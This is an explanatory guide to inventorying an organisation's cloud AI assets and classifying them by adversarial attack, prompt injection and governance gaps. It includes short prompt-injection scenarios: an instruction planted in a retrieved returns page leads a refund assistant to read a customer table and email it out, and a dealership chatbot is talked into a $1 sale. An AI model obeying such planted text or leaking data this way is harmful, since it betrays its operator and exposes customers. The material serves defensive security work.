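# How an organisation inventories its cloud AI assets and classifies them by adversarial attack, prompt injection and governance gaps

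## Background: cloud AI assets and the three threat categories

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software services from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, instead of owning the machines. Companies get artificial intelligence the same way. A developer with access to a cloud account can switch on a language model in minutes, connect it to company documents and put it in front of customers, often without telling the security team. The team therefore has to find out what AI the company has before it can work out what might go wrong with each piece.

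An AI asset is anything an organisation must protect or control because it makes an AI system work: a model, endpoint, agent, dataset, prompt, tool connection or key. A cloud AI asset is one that sits in a cloud account or that the organisation uses as a cloud service. The definition is deliberately broad. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a free guide by more than 170 security specialists and other practitioners, warns that security reviews become difficult when reviewers treat "the AI" as one component.

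### One request to a customer-service assistant

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the assistant on its website, reports a broken parcel and asks for a refund. The text goes to the shop's application, which is ordinary code running in a cloud account. The application looks up the customer and combines the request with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop's developers wrote for the assistant. It also holds a key that proves to the model's provider that the shop may use the model. The application, the system prompt and the key are three assets involved before any model has run.

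The model has no information about the shop's returns policy, so the application fetches it. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): fetching documents and adding them to a model's input so that it can answer from them. Beforehand, the shop cuts its documents into short passages and uses a second, smaller model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings go into a searchable index. When the question arrives, the application finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the input. The assets here are the source documents, the embedding model and the index. The index is a copy of the documents, but it needs its own inventory entry because, as OWASP points out, it rarely enforces the permissions that protected the originals, and deleting a document does not automatically delete its passages from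 the index.

The application then sends the whole bundle to the model endpoint, the network address where a model accepts requests and returns answers. The endpoint and the model are separate assets because the provider can replace the model without changing the address.

To issue a refund, the model returns a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, here the refund function and an order number. The application runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which then writes the reply. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over several steps toward a goal. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires software to reach a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines can meet this test, and the shop's application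 does. Many agents get their tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Both the tool connection and the credential it uses to move money are assets.

Finally, the application writes the question, the retrieved passages and the answer to a log so that developers can trace faults. This log is the eleventh asset and is easy to forget, even though it holds customers' personal details and extracts from internal documents.

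### Four ways of obtaining AI

The shop rented its model, but it could have obtained one in three other ways. The choice determines which of those eleven assets it can inspect or change.

When a company rents a model through a provider's interface, the provider controls the model and the machines that run it, and the company controls the application, prompts, retrieved data, identities and tool permissions. Amazon Bedrock works this way, as do Microsoft's Foundry Tools (until recently Azure AI services) and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (until recently Vertex AI). AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of generative AI into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the company owns. Renting is scope 3, illustrated by a support chatbot very like the shop's. The company can test a rented model but usually cannot inspect its internals. The provider also has to receive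 the input in readable form, so the customer's complaint leaves the shop's systems even when the shop has configured everything well.

A company that trains a model, or fine-tunes one (continues an existing model's training on its own examples), controls the training data, the training process, the tests and the decision to release. The cloud provider controls the machines and, if it hosts the fine-tuned model, much of the base model too. The company also has a problem that companies renting a model do not, because according to AWS, the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train again. AWS therefore advises giving the model the same sensitivity label as the most sensitive data used to train it. The training set also belongs in the inventory long after training ends.

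Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download. A company that hosts such a model controls which file it uses, how it checks the file for tampering, and how it isolates and patches the server. The cloud provider controls the underlying machines and the isolation between customers. The company still depends on whoever trained the model. AWS's matrix has no scope for hosting an unmodified open-weight model because it sorts by who owns the model, not who runs it. This omission matters for an inventory because a self-hosted model can run on a plain virtual machine.

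When a company buys software with AI built in, such as a scheduling program that drafts meeting agendas, the vendor controls the application and the model, and the company controls its data and whatever settings the vendor exposes. Microsoft advises companies to start with this kind of software because it leaves them the least to design and secure. Microsoft also sells such software, but its reasoning holds regardless. The drawback is that the company sees little of how the model behaves or what its developer trained it on.

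Real systems mix these. One request can pass through a rented general-purpose model, a self-hosted classifier and a fine-tuned embedding model, so OWASP recommends recording responsibilities for each component rather than giving the whole product one label. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), goes further and calls for exactly one accountable party per component. In its worked example, which is similar to the shop's assistant, an attacker's text gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and extracts personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such text and for documenting it, the cloud provider for keeping tenants apart, and the application's developer for the input checks and data access controls that should have stopped the leak. The company that deployed the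 chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach. The shop both developed and deployed its assistant, so it has both of those roles, and renting the model has transferred less responsibility than a buyer might assume.

### Unofficial AI

All of this assumes that someone responsible knows the system exists. Shadow AI, sometimes called unofficial AI, is AI that people use or deploy in an organisation without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for it. It is a form of shadow IT, an older term for hardware or software that an IT department never approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects shadow AI to persist because employees take up new services faster than their employers can assess them.

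The reasons for unapproved AI use are mostly ordinary. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, found that some tolerated unapproved tools as a stopgap. One participant expected to block such a tool only after providing an official replacement.

Unofficial AI differs from other unapproved software in three ways, all of them matters of degree. First, it may act with an employee's permissions. An agent on a laptop can run commands and change files with the rights of the person who started it, and the NCSC warns that an attacker who exploits the agent gains the same data, services and privileges. Second, Canale and Soulis note that agents leave behind unapproved scripts, automations and MCP servers. Third, they argue that unofficial AI can therefore multiply in a way that older shadow IT did not. This argument rests on a model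 with stated assumptions, not on measurements, but the leftovers are real and an inventory needs to look for them.

ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, reporting on the same NCSC guidance, explains that a consumer AI service may also store what an employee pastes into it, or use that material to improve the service, unless specific privacy controls are in place. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

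An unofficial tool's behaviour can also change when the provider updates the model. OWASP advises retesting after any change of model, prompt, retrieval source or tool, because the change can invalidate earlier test results. With an unofficial tool, there are usually no earlier results and nobody responsible for noticing the update.

A cloud AI product stores data and updates itself, as ordinary online services do, and runs with its user's rights, as a spreadsheet macro does. It is unusual because it combines these features and also takes its instructions from whatever text reaches it.

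Official and unofficial AI use are harder to separate than the definition suggests. A participant in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* described colleagues using approved technology, with data they had permission to use, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Others had seen AI features appear inside enterprise software without any formal risk assessment. An approval therefore needs to specify both the product and its use.

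CoSAI makes the organisation that uses unofficial AI accountable for detecting it and gives the cloud provider only a supporting role. Vendors sell AI security posture management (AI-SPM) software to do some of this work. It continuously lists AI assets and checks their configuration for weaknesses. Tenable, which sells AI-SPM software, describes a repeating cycle in *What is AI security posture management (AI-SPM)?* The software scans cloud environments for models, AI services and training pipelines, labels what it finds, and works out which people and programs have access. It then checks for faults such as public exposure, disabled logging or unencrypted training data, traces how an attacker could combine them, and proposes repairs. Tenable says such software also finds unofficial AI, but the scan covers only the accounts and services that the company has connected to it, so it misses any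 model in an account that nobody connected.

### The three categories

Once an asset is on the list, the team has to decide what kind of trouble it is open to.

In the narrow sense that suits an inventory, an adversarial attack is any attack other than prompt injection that targets a model through its inputs, training data, files or answers. For example, a thief might adjust a fraudulent order until the shop's fraud-scoring model passes it, or a competitor might collect enough of a model's answers to build a copy.

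Prompt injection is input text or media that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream, so a retrieved document or a tool's output can steer it even when engineers meant that content only as data. The attacker may type the text directly, as when a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1, or plant it in a document that the assistant later retrieves for someone else.

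A governance gap is the absence of a control that makes someone answerable for a model, such as an owner, an approval or a record of origin. It can lead to harm even without an attacker. CoSAI recounts the case of an airline whose chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. A Canadian court ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02.

Standard taxonomies count prompt injection as a kind of adversarial attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the best known of these, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the OECD's summary of it lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the attacks on generative AI. That grouping is sensible for classifying attacks, but an inventory classifies assets, and the two kinds of exposure depend on different facts about an asset. For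 adversarial attacks, the team needs to know who can query the model, who could alter its training data and where its files came from. For prompt injection, it needs to know whether the asset includes a language model, whose text reaches the model and what the model can do in response. The shop's fraud model takes in columns of numbers, so nobody can give it instructions, but a patient thief can still fool it. The shop did not train the refund assistant and has no training set to guard, but anyone who can get text into the returns pages can try to give the assistant orders. If both assets had the same label, the team could not tell from it what to fix.

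An asset can have governance gaps whether or not it is exposed to adversarial attack or prompt injection. A model without an owner may be out of attackers' reach, and an assistant with complete governance records may still be open to prompt injection. One asset can also fall into all three categories.

Getting from an unknown estate to a ranked list takes five steps:

1. Record: the team settles which facts every entry must hold before it starts searching, because a search that brings back only names has to run twice.
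2. Discover: it searches the cloud accounts it knows about, then the devices, networks and bought software where unofficial AI turns up.
3. Merge: it combines the results, since different searches find the same asset under different names, compares them with the official register and estimates what every search missed.
4. Classify: it tests each asset against the three categories, using the recorded facts.
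5. Rank: it puts the cases in order, by how easily an attacker could reach the asset and how much harm would follow.

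## What the inventory records about each asset

Nine types of asset cover nearly everything a search turns up.

| Asset type | What gets its own entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Each version of a rented, self-hosted or fine-tuned model, including small ones such as embedding models |
| Endpoint | Each address at which a model answers |
| Agent | Each application that runs a language model in a loop with tools |
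| Tool or MCP server | Each function an agent can call, or each server that offers such functions |
| Dataset | Training sets, source documents, and logs of questions and answers |
| Vector store | Each searchable index of embeddings |
| System prompt | Each set of standing instructions, by version |
| Notebook or pipeline | Documents in which data scientists write and run code, and jobs that prepare data, train models or refresh indexes |
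| Key or service identity | Each secret that opens an AI service, and each account that software runs under |

The eleven assets involved in the shop's refund request fall into eight of these types. The notebook or pipeline type adds a twelfth, the scheduled job that splits up the returns pages and refreshes the index. A customer's request never uses that job, but anyone who can change the job can change what the assistant reads. Bought software with built-in AI fits the scheme less neatly. The team can enter it as an agent if it takes actions or as an endpoint if it only answers, but will probably have to mark much of the entry as unknown.

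Every entry has the same eleven fields. The right-hand column holds what the developer of the refund assistant might enter.

| Field | What it holds | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A name that stays the same from one scan to the next | Resource name in the cloud account |
| Owner | The person or team answerable for it | Customer-service engineering |
| Model and version | The exact release, not just the product name | Rented model, version unknown |
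| Origin | Who made it and where the organisation got it | Written in-house |
| Input sources | Whose text or data reaches it | Customers, returns pages, tool results |
| Data reachable | What it can read | Returns index, orders |
| Permissions | What it can change or set off | Refunds |
| Outward channels | How information can leave it | Replies, confirmation emails |
| Network exposure | Who can connect to it | Anyone on the internet |
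| Approval status | Which product and which use someone approved, and when | Approved for refunds, March 2026 |
| Date last seen | When a scan or log last found it active | Yesterday |

Identifying a model can be difficult because the same model can have a registry name, a file path and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte of the file produces a different code. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies cooperate, advises recording every identifier a model has. This advice is part of its voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and other parts of an AI system.

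Under the same guidance, authors write "unknown" where they lack a fact. Otherwise, an empty permissions field could mean that the asset has no permissions or that nobody looked, and those two cases call for opposite responses. It also helps to record where each value came from, because a permission that a scanner read from the cloud account deserves more trust than one that a developer remembered. The entry for a key should hold the key's identifier and never the secret itself, because storing secrets would make the inventory a prime target for theft.

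### Links between assets

The refund assistant appears low-risk in the inventory. Its row lists an owner, an approval and access to read orders, and gives refunding a parcel as the worst it can do. The row accurately records what the developer meant the assistant to do. The team could now also record the links between the assistant and everything around it.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | sends requests to | Endpoint of the rented model |
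| Refund assistant | runs as | Service identity "refund-svc" |
| "refund-svc" | may read | Orders and the full customer table |
| Refund assistant | calls | Refund function, email function |
| Refund assistant | retrieves from | Returns index |
| Index-refresh job | copies into the index | Returns pages |
| Outside web agency | may edit | Returns pages |

Suppose someone at the web agency, or someone who has stolen its password, adds an instruction to a returns page. The nightly job copies the page into the index, and the assistant retrieves the instruction when someone next asks about broken parcels. If the model obeys it, the assistant can read the customer table as "refund-svc" and send what it finds through the email function. The assistant's row doesn't list the agency's editing rights or the access to the customer table, which "refund-svc" has because an administrator copied its permissions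 from another program. No row looks unusual on its own. The danger comes from the path between the assets, which a reviewer can see only in a graph, a set of assets joined by links.

If the team copied all this into the assistant's row, the copy would soon be wrong. When an administrator gives "refund-svc" the right to change orders because another program sharing that identity needs it, the assistant gains the right too, even though its code, model and prompt haven't changed. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call this authority drift. In their own example, they drew the open-source agent AutoGPT as a network of tools, external systems, an audit log and a human approver. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, tried to document the language models on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory's own platform. They similarly concluded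 that listing a system's components does not reveal how those components combine into a weakness.

The eleven fields fall into two groups. Some, such as owner, origin and approval status, describe the asset itself. Others, such as input sources, data reachable, permissions and outward channels, depend largely on other assets, so the inventory should derive them from the links between assets each time someone looks them up. A team can start without special software, using one table of assets and one of links. It can also follow the links backwards, for example from a leaked key to every agent that uses it.

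The G7 group's minimum elements supply some of the links, including which components contain or derive from others and how data flows from source to destination. The team has to add the access links, such as who may edit a page and what an identity may read. In the shop's case, those access links made it possible to reach the customer table through a modest refund tool.

### NIST's draft on asset management

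The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing official guidance on AI inventories. Its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its software. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, describes what AI changes about each outcome. It has three columns for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

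The fullest software inventory list from Megas and colleagues covers AI models, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), keys, agents and data, along with "their integrations and permissions". It is close to the nine types above, and the integrations and permissions amount to the links of a graph. This list is in the column on cyber defence. In the column on securing AI systems, they wrote that standard cybersecurity practices apply and that identifying systems with embedded AI "may not always be straightforward", especially purchased ones. Under a literal reading of the draft, the shop would list the keys and permissions of an AI tool that hunts for intruders but not those of its refund assistant. An organisation would do better to use the longer list for all its AI systems.

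The admission about embedded AI is also hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of suppliers, where Megas and colleagues held that the methods for listing third-party services do not change with AI. A supplier list will contain the scheduling program that the shop buys, but not the assistant that the vendor added to that program last month.

For network traffic, the draft proposes four groups:

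- traffic that people inside the organisation generate
- traffic from internal automated processes, such as scheduled jobs
- traffic from internal AI tools, for example when they search the web or use the organisation's resources
- external traffic

Separating out AI traffic would help an organisation find assets missing from its inventory, because an AI traffic flow with no matching entry points to one. Megas and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether external traffic comes from a person or a bot, but they still recommend monitoring connections to model registries and dataset sources, where an attacker might insert a tampered file. They give no method for distinguishing an employee's traffic from that of an agent using the employee's browser and login, which is probably harder.

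They also call for new classifications for AI systems, though they do not propose any, because resources such as training datasets directly affect how an AI system works and where it is vulnerable, in a way not typical of other software. They are more specific about the data inventory, which they give top priority, one level above the software inventory. They say organisations should track where their datasets came from and record new kinds of metadata, such as the changes a training program makes to data in memory, which never appear in the stored files. An unexplained change to a dataset could be a sign of poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to alter the model's behaviour.

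The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. Reviewers found the priority numbers unclear and the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session that April, NIST preferred to drop the numbers and replace the phrase with a statement that no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity program were identified. The new statement would be an improvement in most rows, but it would be hard to defend in the row on software, because the difficulty of finding embedded AI is an AI-specific consideration. By November 2026 the project had become NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". NIST was still reviewing comments, and the December 2025 text remained the latest draft.

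### Bills of materials for AI

NIST's draft covers the organisation as a whole, while an AI-BOM describes a single system in much more depth, so an inventory entry can link to an AI-BOM where one exists. The G7 group sorts the contents of an AI-BOM into seven clusters: the record itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance measures. The group considered adding a separate element for how much a system may decide on its own. It recognised that this matters for security but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through other rules.

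Two file formats already carry such records. SPDX 3.0, maintained by the Linux Foundation, has one profile for AI models and another for datasets. CycloneDX, from OWASP, has a machine-learning version that covers model cards (developers' summaries of a model's uses and limits), training parameters and the origin of data. Nathanson and colleagues compared both formats with their own list of security fields and found strong overlap with SPDX on identity and test results, but very little with CycloneDX 1.6. Because they wrote the list themselves, the low overlap doesn't show that CycloneDX is a poor format in general. Neither format had a proper place for the evidence the researchers cared about most, such as whether a model file can run hidden code when a program loads it.

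Filling in either format by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator for the SPDX profile built on MLflow, an open-source platform that logs training runs. The generator copies structured values, such as training settings and accuracy scores, directly from the log, and uses a language model to fill in descriptive fields from the code and documentation. If a value is missing from one source, it tries the next, and if a licence is unclear, it enters "no assertion".

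Pepe and colleagues ran AIGen on eight open-source projects and graded the 124 fields it produced. They rated 59% perfect and another 32% good, with only minor details missing. The values copied from logs were reliably correct. The language model did well when the code or documentation was explicit, but it sometimes produced made-up information, and the project's files often didn't contain enough information to determine a model's limitations. The researchers had added the MLflow logging themselves, so the result applies to teams that keep such logs. The projects involved image recognition, predictions from tables and recommendations, which differ considerably from an assistant built on a rented language model.

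In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) similarly extended CycloneDX, adding fields for the model's hash, its training data and the conditions under which it ran. They wrote software agents to fill in these fields before, during and after a run. They tested the system on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated version of the locked-down environments where researchers analyse sensitive data. They report 98.7% fidelity when they repeated a run and compared the results, and 63% less manual oversight. The system also matched software components to known vulnerabilities with 96.2% precision, meaning that 96.2% of the matches it reported were correct. Precision does not measure how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

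An automatically generated record can still be false, either because someone changed the model afterwards or because the publisher's statements were wrong. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem by giving every dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of model weights a hash and a digital signature, and by linking each record to the ones it came from. Anyone can then check that the deployed model came from a particular training run on particular data. If a software library has a flaw, users can follow the links to every model that depends on it.

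Safronov and colleagues evaluated TAIBOM by reasoning through four uses, such as detecting tampering and tracing vulnerabilities, and by comparing it with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards. They did not measure its performance in a trial. Their comparison may be unfair to SPDX, because they describe its datasets as generic files although version 3.0 has a dataset profile. They say that "trusted" does not mean secure. A signature can show that nobody has altered a dataset since its owner signed it, but not whether the data was already poisoned.

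Nathanson and colleagues encountered the second possibility, that publishers' statements are false or missing. Their first attempt was a long form with ten categories, which proved "unsustainable at scale" to complete by hand and relied heavily on claims that nobody could verify. When they tried it on their laboratory's platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many questions required information that the publishers had never released. They then switched to testing and built AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), a framework of 41 fields that automated checks fill with evidence.

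AIRS was tested on one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B. It blocked a file in an unsafe format and rejected a part of the model in which one byte had been changed. Its test for whether a model had seen contaminated data did less well. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.646, against 0.512 for a control, on only 30 samples. The file checks look ready to use on self-hosted models, but the contamination test can at best justify a closer look. AIRS does not cover agents, tools or the document stores used in RAG, so it could examine a model that the shop hosted but would miss the path from the returns page to the customer table.

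Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM to fill that gap. It leaves software and training details to the existing formats and adds fields for what an agent is allowed to do: how far it acts alone, which tools it has and what they can change, what it remembers and for how long, which actions need a person's approval, how broad its credentials are, and what it logs. They described 13 open-source agents this way and compared the formats on 16 capabilities. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for an ordinary software bill of materials, 1.5 for an AI-BOM and 2 for a machine-learning one. On 13 of the 16 capabilities, the older formats scored nothing and AgentRiskBOM scored full marks, which is unsurprising because Dutta and Moharir also chose the capabilities. The same caveat applies to their 52 risk scenarios, which they used to test whether a reviewer could tell from the fields that a risk applied.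 The comparison does establish that the older formats have no standard place for approval limits or credential scope.

In a separate test, the researchers made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because comparing two versions of a structured record is easy, but that ease also makes the method practical. A team that keeps these fields can get warnings about authority drift with little extra work, provided that someone updates the record when the agent changes. The researchers also rated how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from each agent's logs and records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that retrieve documents averaged 21.0.

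### Which fields need a person

Software can read much of an entry directly, taking identifiers, permissions and network settings from cloud accounts and the date last seen from logs. It can also calculate a model's hash, but only if the organisation has the model's files. For a rented model, the hash stays unknown and the version is whatever the provider discloses.

A tool such as AIGen can fill in a model's origin by copying its source and licence from the public registry Hugging Face, but the entry is only as good as what the publisher wrote there. Nathanson and colleagues therefore suggest recording a source and a confidence level for each answer, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as a valid answer. For input sources, a scanner can list the folder that feeds an index, but someone has to know that an outside agency edits the folder.

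A person has to establish each asset's owner and approval status, even where a tool appears to fill them in. A cloud resource may still carry a label naming an owner who has left the company, and the team has to learn the approval status from whoever made the decision. The approval limits in AgentRiskBOM also depend partly on what people report. Dutta and Moharir warn that their format relies on accurate declarations, and a declared approval step may not exist in the running code. Such answers can go out of date without a scan detecting it, so Nathanson and colleagues recommend storing the date of each answer and how often someone should review it.

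## Finding AI assets inside known cloud accounts

The search starts in the cloud accounts the team already knows about, because the provider records which resources exist there, who calls them and what they cost. The organisation's own code and the contents of its machines also help find AI that the provider does not recognise as AI.

Suppose the online shop is an AWS customer, and two of its AI assets don't appear in the most obvious place to look. The refund assistant is ordinary application code that calls a rented model through Amazon Bedrock. The shop's data scientists trained the fraud-scoring model and run it on a virtual machine, a rented server on which the customer can install anything.

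### Listings from the control plane

The team can find AI assets through the control plane, the provider's management interface for creating, listing and configuring resources. It needs a credential that can read the account, which it uses to send a list request for each kind of AI resource. The responses contain identifiers and settings, many of which go straight into the inventory's fields.

On AWS, the team lists Bedrock's fine-tuned models, agents and knowledge bases (document collections for RAG), then the endpoints in SageMaker AI, a separate service for training and hosting models. It has to query both because, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, models deployed from that marketplace run on SageMaker AI endpoints even though applications can call them through Bedrock. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* includes operations for listing models, endpoints,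 tuning jobs and RAG collections. On Azure, the team looks for AI resources and the model deployments inside them.

Searching by technical identifier is safer than searching by product name. Google renamed Vertex AI, but its logs still use the service name aiplatform.googleapis.com. Microsoft has replaced the Cognitive Services brand name twice but still uses the resource type Microsoft.CognitiveServices/accounts.

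The request described in AWS's *ListFoundationModels* returns the Bedrock models "that you can use", a result that is easy to misread as a list of the models in use. Customers once had to activate each model by hand, so an active model suggested that somebody wanted it. That ended on 15 October 2025, when AWS gave customers in all its commercial regions immediate access to every serverless model, meaning one that AWS runs without the customer having to set up a machine. Anthropic's models still require a one-time form, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). An account where nobody has ever used AI can therefore return the same list as one with twenty assistants. A model's status in the list refers to its stage between launch and retirement in AWS's catalogue, not to whether the customer uses it.

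Control-plane listings are reliable for assets that someone had to create, such as a fine-tuned model, a managed agent or an endpoint. For rented models, the listings are more useful on Azure, where a customer sets up a named deployment before calling a model, but a listed deployment may have had no traffic for months.

The refund assistant doesn't appear in the inventory because nobody had to create anything in Bedrock to build it. The application sends requests to a model that was already available.

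### Audit logs of model calls

The team can find the assistant by searching the provider's audit log for model calls over a period such as three months and grouping them by caller and model. In the shop's case, the results would include the service identity "refund-svc", the model it calls and the date of its latest call. The team could then fill in the model identifier, which the assistant's developer had entered as unknown.

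This works only if the provider recorded the calls, and the three big providers have different defaults.

| Provider | On by default | Must be switched on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Ordinary calls to models through Bedrock's main endpoint | Calls to Bedrock agents, knowledge bases and flows; some asynchronous and two-way streaming calls; model calls through the second endpoint, bedrock-mantle; the text of prompts and answers |
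| Microsoft Azure | Request counts for each deployment; a log of administrative operations | Stored logs of individual requests, for each resource separately |
| Google Cloud | A log of administrative changes, such as creating an endpoint | Audit logs of model calls |

AWS records API calls in CloudTrail. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that a log entry includes the caller's identity and network address, the time and the model. Without further setup, the team can view only recent events. A "trail" keeps a continuing record and covers all regions by default if someone creates it in the AWS console. AWS classes calls to managed agents as "data events", which cost extra and aren't logged until someone selects them. A team that relies on the defaults can therefore see an application calling a model directly but miss one calling a Bedrock agent.

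The second endpoint causes a similar problem. It accepts requests written for OpenAI's and Anthropic's software libraries, so developers can easily move existing applications to AWS. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that its model calls are also data events, and that searches filtered on Bedrock's usual source name will not find them. AWS's example log entry lists the calling software as OpenAI's Python library, but the model is Anthropic's Claude, so the team should identify the model from the model field, not from the library.

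When a model streams its answer piece by piece, AWS logs the original call and then a second event when the stream ends. Both have the same event name and caller, so a simple tally counts each streamed call twice. Counting only entries of the type "AwsApiCall" leaves out the second event.

On Google Cloud, a team that has never changed the logging settings has no audit history of model calls. It can start collecting today, but an application that runs once a month may take a month to appear. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that the logs attribute every call made with a standard API key to the service account behind the key. If five programs share the key, they appear as one caller. Calls made with keys for Google's "express mode" leave no audit log of model use that the customer can read.

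Azure automatically counts requests by deployment, model and version, so the team can quickly see which deployments are busy, but it doesn't break those counts down by caller. To store logs of individual requests, someone has to create a diagnostic setting on each resource and pay for the storage.

None of this requires recording what people typed. AWS offers that as a separate feature, which is off by default, set for one account and region at a time, and unavailable for the second endpoint, according to its *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. A team that only wants to know which applications exist can leave it off and avoid adding another sensitive dataset to the inventory.

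### Billing records

Providers charge for model calls whether or not the customer has switched on logging, so the team can use the bill to check the logs. It filters the itemised charges for every account it pays for, keeping those for AI services and for machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. This produces a list of accounts, services and amounts. If a Google Cloud project has charges for Gemini but no record of model calls, the logging is probably off.

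Microsoft's cost analysis can break spending down to individual deployments, with a delay of about five hours. On AWS, a team can miss Bedrock models if it checks only the charges and subscriptions in AWS Marketplace, the AWS store for other companies' products. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* lists eleven providers whose Bedrock models are not sold through that store, including Amazon, Meta, Google and Mistral AI.

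A bill doesn't show what an application does or whose text reaches it, and use covered by a free allowance can be hard to spot. An assistant with access to the full customer table can cost less than a harmless experiment, so it would be a mistake for the team to ignore AI charges below a spending threshold.

For a self-hosted model, the cloud bill shows only the server it runs on. An expensive GPU server may be hosting a model, so it is worth asking whoever runs it what it is used for. The shop's fraud model doesn't need a GPU, so its server looks like any other on the bill.

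### Code and infrastructure templates

The team can find AI before anyone runs it by searching the organisation's code repositories and infrastructure templates, which are files that tell an automated tool which cloud resources to create. The search looks for AI libraries such as LangChain or PyTorch, the addresses of model services, and templates that create AI resources. It returns a file and a line number, usually with the names of the people who last changed the file. Those people are a good first guess at who owns the asset or knows who does.

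For an agent built in-house, the code is often also the best place to find the system prompt and the list of tools. The call log would show "refund-svc" sending requests to a model, while the code would show that the model's answer can trigger a refund.

A match does not prove that an asset exists, because repositories contain many abandoned experiments, and a program may install an AI library without using it. The scan also misses code outside the connected repositories, such as a notebook on a data scientist's server. It can also miss a model that developers call with an ordinary web request instead of an AI library, if they keep the model's address in a settings file that the scanner doesn't read. Searching for both libraries and addresses finds more than searching for either alone.

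Teams sometimes reuse an existing vulnerability scan to find AI assets, with uneven results. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a cloud security product, can search for containers (programs packaged with the software they need) built with generative AI libraries. The query in Microsoft's *Explore risks to pre-deployment generative AI artifacts* returns container images (the stored packages from which containers start) with known vulnerabilities. It would miss a container whose libraries are fully patched, even if the container's agent could do a lot of damage.

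### Virtual machines, containers and storage

The fraud model is still missing because the control plane records the resources that a customer requests, and the shop requested a server. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* explains how this works on Azure, where every resource has a type. A virtual machine's type is Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines, whether it runs a payroll program, a fraud model or a large language model. Azure's activity log records operations "as seen from outside that resource", such as starting the machine, so it doesn't record someone starting a model inside it. AWS and Google Cloud customers face the same problem with models on ordinary servers.

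The team therefore has to scan server disks, container images and storage buckets (the cloud's equivalent of shared folders) for model files and for serving software, which loads a model and answers requests. Signs include file endings such as .safetensors and .gguf, and programs such as vLLM and Ollama. Some scanners run a small program on each machine, while others examine a copy of the disk, which avoids disturbing the running server. The scan reports the machine or bucket, the file path and, ideally, a hash that the team can compare with those of published model files to work out the model's origin.

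Large language models are fairly easy to find by scanning for their files, which are huge and come in a few common formats. A fraud-detection model is harder to find because it may be a file of only a few megabytes, in a general-purpose format that Python programs use for all sorts of data. It would be better to scan machines for machine-learning libraries and then ask the owners what their programs do.

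A list of installed software is a poor substitute for such a scan. Canale and Soulis point out that the software inventories kept by device-security tools miss agents that have no installer and do not show whether anyone uses the installed tools. The same limits apply to cloud servers, where a script copied onto a machine may not count as an installed product, and a model file may be left over from a test and not in use.

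Containers can also start, answer requests and disappear between scans. Scanning the organisation's container image registry catches many of them, but not those that download their model only after starting. A scanner cannot examine files on encrypted disks without the right key permissions.

### The AI Trust OS test

Published tests of this kind of discovery are scarce. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) proposed software that finds AI systems automatically and adds unregistered ones to the organisation's register. They ran it on 6 April 2026, connected to eight services, including Bedrock.

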